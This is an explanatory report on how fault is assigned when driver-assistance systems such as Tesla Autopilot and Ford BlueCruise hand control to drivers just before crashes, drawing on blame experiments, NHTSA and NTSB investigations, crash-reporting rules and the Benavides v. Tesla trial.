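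Avery's second experiment compared an AI with a human in the same role. He asked 130 people about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant couldn't pay and spent a significant time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Half the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and half that it came from a human expert. Participants put more of the fault on the judge when the recommendation came from an AI. On a scale where 0 meant that the judge was definitely at fault, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert, a fairly small difference of 0.41 standard deviations. Participants who saw an actor as more capable of moral judgement also tended to assign that actor more fault, which may explain why the AI received less.

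When Avery repeated the AI version with 80 new participants, he told half of them about research showing that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. The average rose from 38.3 to 49.4, close to equal fault. This suggests that expert testimony or a jury instruction could help a driver, though the information was strongly worded and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The bail decision is also an imperfect comparison with a car, because a judge has time to reject a recommendation.

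### When the human and the machine both make mistakes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, ran three studies of cars with a main driver and a supervisor, either of which could be a human or a machine. In a "missed intervention", the main driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian and the supervisor did nothing, so both made a mistake. In a "bad intervention", the main driver was on a safe course, but the supervisor swerved and killed a pedestrian.

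The first study had 786 participants and the second had 779, all US residents recruited online. They used 100-point scales to rate how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. In the second study, the machine side was either the car itself or its manufacturer. The table combines the blame and causation ratings, as the researchers did. Its last column divides the machine's rating by the human's and machine's combined ratings to give a rough fault share, which the researchers did not calculate.

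| Who made a mistake | Study 1: human, machine | Study 2: human, machine | Machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the supervising human | 87, 16 | 83, 22 | 16–21% |
| Both, with the machine driving | 73, 57 | 70, 60 | 44–46% |
| Only the supervising machine | 19, 84 | 24, 78 | 77–81% |

People did blame the human more when both made mistakes, but they still gave the machine substantial blame, and they blamed it heavily when it alone was wrong. In the second study, a fully automated car with no human supervisor received a blame rating of 76, and a careless supervisor lowered the rating for the same mistake only to 60.

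*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020), the published version, reports five studies instead of the preprint's three. When both drivers made mistakes, the human received more blame in all five, by 16.9, 17.5, 3.6, 10.7 and 2.6 points. The two versions agree closely on the first two studies but appear to conflict on the third, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The preprint reports that it made no difference whether the driver was human or a machine, while the published version reports a small but statistically significant effect.

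The disagreement probably comes from the analysis. In the third study, the preprint's averages for missed interventions show humans receiving about 3.7 points more blame, almost the same as the published 3.6. But the preprint used a different statistical model, a stricter threshold for significance and 586 participants in the relevant conditions, compared with 389 in the published version. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size varies too much between studies for any single figure to represent jurors in general.

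Some experiments suggest the opposite. Robertson describes one by Liu and Du in which the automation asked the driver to take over, but the driver failed to do so because of their own errors. Participants were still more likely to blame the automation. Robertson suggests that they doubted whether people can reasonably take over at a moment's notice. Rachlinski and Wistrich found that sitting judges assigned more fault to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver, and awarded more compensation when the vehicle caused the accident. So the bias that Avery found may depend on how the accident is described and who is judging it.

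### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 article that Avery and Robertson both discuss, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can become a "moral crumple zone" for automated systems. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the operators absorb the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

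One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. A faulty device caused the autopilot to disconnect, and the pilots then made a series of fatal errors. Elish argues that the pilots received most of the blame while the mechanical fault became an afterthought. The response to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 looks similar. Avery describes the automation as handing control to the safety driver at the last second. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide, while a prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, as Awad and Levine note. But the driver had been looking down just before the crash, and the Air France pilots did make serious errors, so we can't tell from cases like these how much of the blame was undeserved.

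The experiments support Elish's claim that people tend to put more blame on the human when a human and a machine fail together, even when the human was at a disadvantage. Avery doubts her explanation, however, because his participants had no reason to protect the reputation of an invented system. He thinks it more likely that people look for someone capable of moral responsibility and find only the human operator.

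The idea fits less well when the human has done nothing wrong. In Awad and colleagues' studies, participants gave a human who was driving safely a blame rating of only 19 to 24 when the machine wrongly took over. They gave passengers in fully automated cars about 30, even though the passengers had no control. But they also gave some blame to the manufacturers of ordinary cars that a human had crashed, so they seem to have spread a little blame to everyone involved, not just to humans.

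### How much fault a late handover could move

Neither Avery's car experiment nor the three studies in the preprint compared the same crash with and without a handover, so they don't show how much difference an abort makes. In the running example, both the automation and the driver failed to deal with the stationary vehicle. If jurors know this, the closest comparison is a missed intervention, in which the machine's share of the blame was already about 45% without a handover. Telling jurors that the automation then gave up control one second before impact might not reduce its share further, and could increase it if they see the abort as a second failure.

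If jurors see only "driver in control" and assume that the human had been driving all along, they would think that only the human had made a mistake. In the studies, the machine's share of the blame in such cases was 16% to 21%. A change that cut the machine's share from 45% to 20% would reduce the manufacturer's bill by more than half if crashes stayed the same, and would save money unless it made crashes at least 2.25 times as likely. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because the human in the studies' scenarios swerved into a pedestrian, which people may judge more harshly than a failure to brake.

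None of these figures reflect the lawyers, experts and deliberation of a real trial. The *Benavides* jury heard evidence about both McGee's behaviour and Autopilot's design, and assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. That is only one verdict, and it concerned a disputed override rather than an abort. A late handover is least likely to shift blame when the claimant can show when the automation gave up control, explain how long a person needs to respond and identify a design that would have prevented the crash.

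## Have driver-assistance systems given up control just before crashes, and why?

Tesla's Autopilot gave up control just before impact in a group of crashes that NHTSA examined closely, but the agency has not explained why. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that manages speed through Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and keeps the car in its lane through Autosteer. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE21-020, because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting stationary vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents. It upgraded this to a fuller investigation, EA22-002, in June 2022. By then it had identified 16 such crashes into emergency vehicles and road-maintenance trucks, which had injured 15 people and killed one. NHTSA wrote in its summary announcing the upgrade, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), that on average "Autopilot aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the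 first impact".

### What NHTSA found in the 16 crashes

The cars gave forward collision warnings just before impact in most of the crashes. Automatic emergency braking, a separate safety function that brakes when a collision is imminent, intervened in about half. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

NHTSA had more detailed data for 11 of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars had detected every driver's hands on the wheel. Nine of the 11 cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before impact, and four of those nine gave none at all during that final use of Autopilot. Most of these drivers were supervising properly by Autopilot's measure.

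In a lawsuit, Tesla could point to the eight seconds in which the driver should have seen the hazard. A claimant could point to the driver having sole control for less than a second, and to a monitoring system that accepted hands on the wheel as attention. The eight seconds probably matter more to the driver's fault, because a Level 2 driver must watch the road the whole time. But NHTSA noted that a driver's misuse of a system does not rule out a defect, especially if the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

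NHTSA did not find that the aborts were meant to shift blame, or that keeping control for the last second would have prevented any of the crashes. It published only the average time between abort and impact, so the aborts may have varied a lot in timing, and in cause. For example, if 15 aborts came half a second before impact and one came eight seconds before, the average would still be under a second.

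### Why Autopilot might have let go

A company that wanted drivers to look responsible could program its system to give up control whenever a crash was imminent. The timing in the 16 crashes fits that explanation, but it also fits several innocent ones, because the last second before a crash is when software reaches situations it can't handle, emergency braking starts, and drivers notice the danger.

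One innocent explanation is that the system is responding to a fault. As a car approaches a fire engine parked across its lane, the fire engine may hide the lane markings, or the planning software may find no safe path. Software that stops steering when it has no valid plan would then disengage at the last moment. UN Regulation No 171 requires something similar of Level 2 systems that detect they have passed their limits. The serious failure in such a crash is that the car detected the obstacle so late.

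Autopilot might also have aborted to make way for automatic emergency braking. That wouldn't have made the car less safe, because it would have kept braking, and probably harder. But emergency braking intervened in only about half of the crashes, so this can't easily explain the aborts in the others.

The driver may also have overridden the automation by braking or steering in response to the collision warning. NHTSA's word "aborted" suggests that the system disengaged by itself, but the agency did not define the word. The finding that drivers took no evasive action covers only the period up to two seconds before impact, so it does not rule out a later reaction.

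| Explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Blame-shifting design | The software aborts when it predicts a crash, even though its sensors work and it could still brake; internal documents discuss liability |
| Fault response | An error precedes the abort, and the same error causes aborts when no crash is near |
| Handoff to emergency braking | Emergency braking starts as Autopilot stops, and the car slows at least as hard afterwards |
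| Driver input | Force on the brake pedal or steering wheel passes the override threshold before Autopilot stops |

Investigators would need precise timing to use these tests. A warning, the driver hitting the brake, an abort and the start of emergency braking can all happen within one second. An event data recorder that samples twice a second can't reliably put them in order, and even a faster one wouldn't show why Autopilot stopped. Investigators need the manufacturer's internal log of the software's states and errors to determine that.

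They would also need to examine aborts that weren't followed by crashes. If Autopilot often aborts on empty roads when it loses the lane markings, the aborts before crashes are more likely to be responses to faults. If it aborts mainly when a collision is near and its view is clear, the likely explanations are a handoff to emergency braking or a design meant to shift blame. Braking data from after the abort would help distinguish between those two.

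Vehicle data alone can't establish the motive, because a company may keep a response to system faults that was designed innocently for the legal benefits it brings. The 16 crashes also aren't evidence that a learning system learned to give up control before crashes on its own.

In the 2019 Banner crash, Autopilot stayed on until the car hit the truck's trailer, so it did not always abort before a crash. This is only weak evidence against Autopilot being deliberately designed to do so, because it may not have detected the trailer, and software can't abort in response to a crash it doesn't predict. On the public evidence, the innocent explanations are more likely, because each relies on something that software or drivers ordinarily do. But NHTSA has not published the data that would rule out a deliberate design.

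### What the closing analysis added

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. Its closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. The other 467 fell into three groups:

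- 211 frontal collisions with a vehicle or obstacle in the car's path
- 145 crashes in which the car lost grip, for example on a wet road
- 111 crashes in which the driver had inadvertently overridden Autosteer

The frontal collisions were the deadliest group, with 13 fatal crashes and 14 deaths, and they most resemble the 16 crashes from 2022. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal collisions, according to its longer account of the analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

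| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In over half of these crashes, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. But in the 135 incidents with usable data, 82% of drivers either did not brake or began braking less than a second before the crash. Many of these drivers had still met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention.

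NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged and was permissive in its operation, a combination that made Tesla an outlier among the manufacturers the agency compared. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, and accepted in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. NHTSA therefore established a safety defect without having to decide who was in control at impact or why. Neither of its closing documents mentions the last-second aborts.

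### Overrides that drivers do not notice

The 111 inadvertent overrides involve a different kind of handover, in which the driver turns or pushes the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but cruise control maintains the car's speed. If the driver doesn't realise that Autosteer has stopped, nobody is steering, and the car drifts out of its lane and usually off the road.

NHTSA examined 446 of the 956 crashes in detail, using video, event data recorders and logs. Of these, 55 involved an inadvertent override, and 43 of those 55 happened less than five seconds after it. The agency counted one injury and no deaths in the 55 override crashes, compared with 49 injuries and 10 deaths in the 143 frontal collisions in the same sample.

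Fault is still harder to assign when a driver overrides the automation without noticing. Once a claimant proves that the automation aborted less than a second before impact, it is obvious that the driver had too little time to stop the car. After an unnoticed override, the log correctly shows that the driver ended the automation and then had several seconds to steer. At 100 km/h, a car travels 139 metres in five seconds. A juror could easily conclude that the driver chose to take over and then drove off the road.

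It is unclear whether the driver knew they were steering, and a record of speed and steering can't show this directly. Investigators would have to find out what the display showed, whether the car gave an audible signal and where the driver was looking. They could also examine the steering after the override, since drivers who know they are steering usually make small corrections.

The way a car checks for attention could contribute to the problem. If the monitor measures force on the wheel, drivers may tug the wheel to pass the check, and a slightly stronger tug could turn off the automated steering. NHTSA did not say how often this caused the crashes, but attributed them mainly to inattentive drivers combined with Autopilot's design.

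In the cars that NHTSA tested, other manufacturers' systems already suspended lane centring while the driver steered and resumed it without further action by the driver, whereas Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off. This comparison would help a claimant show that a safer design was feasible.

### How long before a crash automation still counts

Regulators and companies use look-back windows so that a crash still counts if the automation stopped just before impact. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a system at Level 2 or above was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash through the end of the crash.

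The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 for three years. For Level 2 cars, it covers crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The agency also counts the automation as "engaged" if the car rejected or aborted an attempt to switch it on during those 30 seconds. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which asks for permission to continue collecting the reports, keeps the 30-second rule.

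In its 2020 Impact Report, Tesla stated that its safety statistics counted any crash in which Autopilot had been deactivated within the previous five seconds. InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* quotes almost identical wording. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, found the same window in Tesla's November 2025 report on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, the company's more capable Level 2 system. Tesla explained there that the five seconds allow for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control.

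An abort one second before impact falls inside both windows. If Tesla applied its rule as stated, it could not have used such aborts to remove crashes from its published Autopilot figures, which makes that motive for a deliberate last-second abort less plausible. To fall outside the five-second window, an abort would have to come much earlier, when an alert driver might still avoid the crash.

But Tesla's five-second window can be too short. Given the reaction times in the previous section, a driver slowed by the automation may need control about 6.2 seconds before reaching an obstacle at 100 km/h. If the automation stopped six seconds before the obstacle, that driver could still crash, and Tesla would not count it as an Autopilot crash in its statistics. NHTSA's order would cover the crash if it was severe enough. Koopman argues that Tesla's shorter window leaves out crashes that the automation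 may have contributed to.

Of the 55 crashes in NHTSA's detailed sample that involved an inadvertent override, up to 12 came five seconds or more after the override. Tesla's window might exclude these, while a 30-second window would probably include most of them. NHTSA did not publish the exact intervals, so the number excluded could be smaller.

The drawback of a longer window is that it includes crashes in which the automation played no part. A driver might take over deliberately, drive normally for 20 seconds and then hit another car through carelessness. Including such crashes does little harm in NHTSA's order, which is meant to identify crashes that need further investigation, but it would matter more in a comparison of safety records. A good comparison would publish results for several windows, so that readers could see how much the choice of window changed them.

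Neither time window for counting crashes determines how a jury should divide fault. Even if every official table counts a crash as an automation crash, the log presented in court can show that the driver was in control, so a late handover could still help the manufacturer in court.

The 30-second rule can also mislead in the other direction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported on new federal records. Under NHTSA's definition, "engaged" does not establish that the automation was on at impact, let alone that it caused a death. Manufacturers may also ask the agency to keep the name of the system's version confidential, so the public crash report may not show which system was on.

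### Two crashes in which the driver took over

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 with its motorway assistance system on hit a concrete barrier at roadworks in Anhui province, China. Three people died. According to a timeline Xiaomi published a few days later, the car was travelling at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. About a second later, the driver took over, braking and steering. The car hit the barrier one to three seconds after that, and its last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

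On this account, the driver was in control at impact because the driver had responded to a warning. The log would record an override, but the important question is whether the warning came early enough. Xiaomi gave the times only to the nearest second, so the answer is unclear. At those speeds, the car covered about 30 metres a second and needed roughly 65 metres to stop with hard braking. The driver could not have stopped with one second left after taking over, but might have with three. The timeline also comes from Xiaomi and is not an official finding about the cause.

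In a very different crash, on 19 June 2026 in Katy, Texas, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through a junction where the road ended and hit a house, killing a person inside. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings in July. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had fully pressed the accelerator before the crash. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

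News reports differ on which system was on. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot. Fortune (2026) carried an account in which he told them the self-driving software was on. The system was FSD (Supervised), according to the NTSB, and the driver manually overrode it with the accelerator.

Tesla had made much the same claim within days of the crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a post by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving work, that said the driver had pressed the accelerator fully, reached 73 mph and kept pressing after the crash. The NTSB data support the main part of that claim. Drivers also have reasons to blame the automation, and detailed vehicle data can protect a manufacturer from a mistaken or false accusation.

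The Next Web reports that the NTSB found that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash, but the NTSB is still determining the probable cause. Its preliminary report omits when the driver pressed the pedal and what the car did immediately before. If the driver did lose consciousness, he did not override the system deliberately. However, The Next Web also reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Those searches might explain why someone would press the accelerator deliberately, but they don't show what he was doing that evening.

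The word "override" can also obscure which parts of the automation stayed on. In the crashes NHTSA analysed, drivers cancelled the steering while cruise control continued. Pressing the accelerator can have the opposite effect. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* reports that the car's message in the *Benavides* crash was "Cruise control will not brake". A log with a single on-or-off entry can't record a partial handover like these. The NTSB's preliminary text does not specify which FSD functions remained active in Katy.

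### NHTSA's later Tesla investigations

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it opened another, RQ24009, to assess whether the recall had worked. The recall was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce "mode confusion", in which drivers misunderstand what the automation is doing, such as when they override Autosteer without noticing. If the new warnings promptly tell drivers that Autosteer has stopped, they could prevent crashes. They could also make the crash record fairer, because an override entry would then be better evidence that the driver knew Autosteer had stopped.

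NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility could help explain late handovers. It began in October 2024 and covered about 2.4 million cars and four crashes, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese repost of a Xinhua news agency report. Emirates 24|7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that NHTSA escalated the investigation, which now covers 3.2 million cars, in March 2026 over concerns that FSD may fail to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. If FSD doesn't detect poor visibility, it may not hand over control until it is nearly too late. If investigators find such a delay, it would be evidence that a fault caused the late aborts in those crashes, though not necessarily in the 16 Autopilot crashes.

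In October 2025, NHTSA opened a further investigation into traffic violations by about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. Sina Auto lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, with cars running red lights or changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The concern here is mainly that the automation does something dangerous while still in control, rather than that it gives up control, so the driver has to notice and override it. A driver who intervenes just before impact could appear in the log as being in control, even though the car made the original mistake.

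Tesla's *Article 39*, part of its case for European approval of FSD, describes a safer handover for inattentive drivers. After prolonged inattention, the car displays "Take Over Immediately" and then slows to a stop if the driver does not respond, rather than simply giving up control. But this sequence offers little help if the system detects an obstacle only a second before impact, because it begins after the driver has been inattentive for some time.

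Tesla also wants an exemption from UN rules so that FSD can start manoeuvres when the car has detected that the driver is distracted. In Tesla's North American data, about 13 million of 513 million lane changes (2.5%) happened within seven seconds after a driver monitoring warning. Tesla presents the low percentage as evidence that drivers are attentive, and reports far fewer collisions during lane changes with FSD than with manual driving. But if one of those 13 million manoeuvres goes wrong, a recently distracted driver may have little time to correct it.

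On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few of its Cybercabs, which lack permanently attached steering wheels and pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit the agency opened that day into how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards, not into whether they have crashed. Without a wheel or pedals, the car could not hand control to a passenger just before a crash.

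## What do manufacturers record and disclose about their own crashes?

Investigators often need the manufacturer's logs to find out whether a car's automation was on before a crash and, if it shut off, why. Manufacturers largely decide what those logs contain, because no US rule requires Level 2 systems to record their own operation in a crash. The NTSB (2026) noted the lack of such a rule when it announced its findings on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Its full report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), describes in unusual detail what Ford recorded.

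### Two crashes with BlueCruise on

In both crashes, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. In San Antonio, on 24 February 2024, the Ford hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, eight days later, a Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota, and both died.

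The Philadelphia and San Antonio crashes show how easily someone could misjudge fault from an incomplete log, even when the manufacturer cooperates. They are not evidence about late handovers, because BlueCruise stayed on until impact in Philadelphia and apparently in San Antonio too.

Each car had three modules that could store crash data. The airbag module, which contains the event data recorder, kept five seconds of speed, braking and steering data. The driver monitoring module kept five seconds of data on where the driver was looking, plus one photograph. The BlueCruise module was meant to store the state of the automation, what the sensors had detected and any collision warning. It was meant to cover only the last two seconds before impact, at five samples a second.

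In the Philadelphia crash, the module's two seconds of data were too short to show how long the driver had a clear view of the Elantra. At her speed, the road's shape allowed about five seconds, unless another vehicle was in the way. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have blocked her view before it swerved around the stopped cars. When the data begin, the sensors were tracking a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, that was already in the next lane, so the NTSB could not determine when it had changed lanes.

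The missing three seconds could have helped either side, depending on when the Genesis moved over. If it swerved at the last moment, the Ford's driver had much less time to react than the road's shape suggests. If it moved over earlier, both she and the sensors had more time to detect the Elantra, which the sensors registered only 0.4 seconds before impact.

### Entries that could mislead a court

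Several entries in the Philadelphia data are accurate, or at least record what the software computed, but would mislead someone who read them alone.

| Entry or gap | Possible misreading | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning requested in the last 0.2 seconds | The driver ignored a warning | Ford |
| Vehicle ahead "moving" from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact | A moving car was hiding the Elantra | The driver, perhaps Ford |
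| Driver attentive, with high confidence | The driver was watching the road | The driver |
| "Override" 0.2 seconds after impact | The driver had taken over | Ford |
| No data on the speed-limit function | The driver alone chose the speed | Ford |

The module stored the software's request for a collision warning, but not whether the car then gave one. A warning that late would have been useless anyway. A summary listing only "collision warning: yes" would hide both facts. The lack of a record of the warning itself could also hurt Ford after another crash, if the car sounded a warning in time and the driver denied hearing it.

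The module defaults to "moving" when the sensors detect no vehicle. Only someone who knows this, or notices the "no vehicle" entries beside it, would realise that the system had detected nothing in the lane for a full second.

The "override" entries look most like the "driver in control" entry in the running example. One concerns emergency braking and the other cruise control, and both first appear in the sample 0.2 seconds after impact. BlueCruise's status also changes to "off" after the crash. The NTSB doesn't explain the overrides, but the crash cut the car's speed by almost 40 mph in under a third of a second, which could easily have thrown the driver against the pedals or the steering wheel. A report without the times would list an override and BlueCruise as off, as if the driver had taken over. Even with the times, an error of a few tenths of a second in matching two modules' clocks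 could make the override appear to come before the crash.

The driver monitoring system recorded that the Philadelphia driver looked towards the windscreen for the whole five seconds. But its photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows her left hand holding a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. When its investigators then had someone in another Mach-E look at a phone held in the same place, the system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time.

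Her lawyer could use the attentiveness rating to argue that even a careful driver would have hit the Elantra, and Ford could use it to argue that its monitoring had no reason to intervene. The photograph undermines both arguments because it suggests that she was distracted and that the system failed to detect it. The NTSB also estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit.

The San Antonio driver also received a good rating, with medium to high confidence, although he looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds. He spent the other four looking at directions to a charging station on the central screen. The system gave an alert after a driver looked away for five seconds, but a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A manufacturer could truthfully report "no distraction alert in the last five seconds" for this crash, but readers would learn almost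 nothing about the driver's attention. Data that the car had sent to Ford was more informative, showing alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact.

The photograph from San Antonio could mislead in the other direction. One of the driver's eyes appears closed and the other half open, so a juror might think he was falling asleep. But the gaze data show his eyes moving between the screen and the road, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

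Missing data can matter as much as misleading data. The Mach-E has an optional function that adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit and lets drivers choose a speed up to 20 mph above it. By Ford's design, no module recorded whether the function was on or which limit it had detected. The car was doing 72 mph on the Philadelphia road, where the posted limit was 45 mph but the car's map listed 55. The function would have allowed 72 mph under the map's limit but not under the posted one. So the car may have missed the signs, or the driver may have left the function off and chosen the speed herself. The first possibility puts more of the blame on Ford. The NTSB found that both her speeding and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise contributed to the crash, but it couldn't determine whether the car had missed the signs or the function was off.

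In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost electrical power, but police photographs and video show its hazard lights flashing afterwards. The NTSB could not determine why the module recorded nothing. The missing data might equally have helped Ford, so its absence isn't evidence of concealment.

Police could read the airbag modules themselves. Investigators needed Ford to retrieve and decrypt the data from the other two modules, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. The NTSB said that without this help, investigators could not have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Ford helped and had recorded most of the data voluntarily, but a manufacturer that recorded less would have given the NTSB less to criticise.

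### Crashes the manufacturer doesn't hear about

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after two weeks, when its staff saw the driver's post on an internet forum for Mach-E owners. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB. The NTSB had heard about it only because a state police officer asked whether its investigators had any experience with BlueCruise.

Ford had ways of collecting data from both cars, but none that would reliably identify a crash that happened with BlueCruise on. One programme sent Ford a continuous record of BlueCruise's operation, but the record stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio crash and missed the whole Philadelphia trip. The programme also didn't report whether the airbags had gone off. The Philadelphia car automatically called the emergency services, but the crash data it sent to Ford in connection with that call didn't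 include whether BlueCruise was on.

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, the deadline for reporting a crash starts when the manufacturer learns of it. Ford reported the San Antonio crash the day after it saw the forum post, within the one-day limit that then applied to fatal crashes. A manufacturer can therefore comply with the order while knowing little about its cars' crashes, and knowing less reduces the number that appear under its name.

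The federal figures suggest that this effect is large. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes through telemetry, while Ford's reports list telemetry as the source for only two. According to the description of one of those two, the driver had told Ford about the crash. Some of the difference must come from how many cars each company has on the road, how much people use the automation and how well it works. But more than half of the 2023 models from a group of large manufacturers, including Ford but not Tesla, had Level 2 capability, so the NTSB thinks many crashes probably go unreported.

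Tesla's data are incomplete too. In its closing analysis of Autopilot, NHTSA found that Tesla's telemetry had missed some crashes with Autopilot on, including severe ones. A car can send its data only if it has a mobile connection and the crash hasn't damaged its antenna. Tesla also mostly receives data on crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device, and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA concluded that the true rate of crashes with Autopilot on is uncertain.

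These gaps make the count of Autopilot crashes too low, but they make Autopilot look safer relative to manual driving only if telemetry misses a larger share of crashes with Autopilot on than with it off. For example, if it misses 30% of crashes with Autopilot on and 10% of the others, Autopilot's relative crash rate will look about 22% lower than it is. People outside Tesla can't easily check whether the shares differ, because estimating the missing crashes requires a second source, such as police records, that also shows whether the automation was on.

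Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because it had reported many crashes several months after they happened. For most of these, the order had required a report within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Late reports can delay a regulator in noticing a pattern, and a manufacturer with a defective design saves money during that delay. They don't change the evidence in any one lawsuit.

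### The data Tesla said it did not have

*Benavides v. Tesla*, the lawsuit over George McGee's 2019 crash in Key Largo, raises a different problem because the car recorded the crash in detail and sent the data to Tesla. Neima Benavides sued Tesla in April 2021 on behalf of Naibel Benavides Leon's estate, according to a pre-trial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025).

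Electrek (2025), a news site openly critical of Tesla over the case, gives the most detailed account of what happened to the data. Within about three minutes of the crash, the car packed its video, event data recorder readings and other data into one file, a "collision snapshot", and uploaded it to Tesla's server. The car then deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla told them the file didn't exist.

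The plaintiffs hired Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents, to examine the car's Autopilot computer. He found traces of the file and of the server's confirmation that it had arrived. The computer had "unlinked" the file. Unlinking normally removes a file from the computer's index, but the contents can survive until something overwrites them. Moore testified that Tesla had had the data "within minutes of this crash". A Tesla software engineer could not explain how the Autopilot data had been deleted or moved, according to Law360's *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* (2025).

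Tesla replied that it had made an honest mistake. The Spokesman-Review quotes Tesla's side as saying of the data, "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," and adding that it turned out to be extremely helpful. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the related costs.

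Tesla had therefore received data it later said it did not have, but the claim that it hid the data deliberately remains an allegation. Deleting a local file after a successful upload is also an ordinary way to save space. But the design left Tesla with the only complete and readily accessible copy, so the injured people depended on the company to search its servers properly. Without an expert who could recover deleted files, they would probably have gone to trial without the data, and nobody would have known it was missing.

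The case is a rare example of a claimant proving what happened to the evidence, the probability of which the earlier calculation called q. One example isn't enough to estimate q, because nobody can count the cases in which similar data stayed on a server. It does suggest that proof is expensive. The plaintiffs needed the physical computer, a specialist and several years of litigation, and their case was valuable enough to pay for them. A claimant with a broken arm and $50,000 in medical bills would struggle to find a lawyer willing to do the same.

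### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Before the trial, Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025), which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. She also dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation.

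Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. It argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause and that Tesla had given extensive warnings. It also argued that the jury should never have heard the evidence about the missing data, because that evidence was irrelevant to whether the car was defective and wrongly suggested that the company had hidden something.

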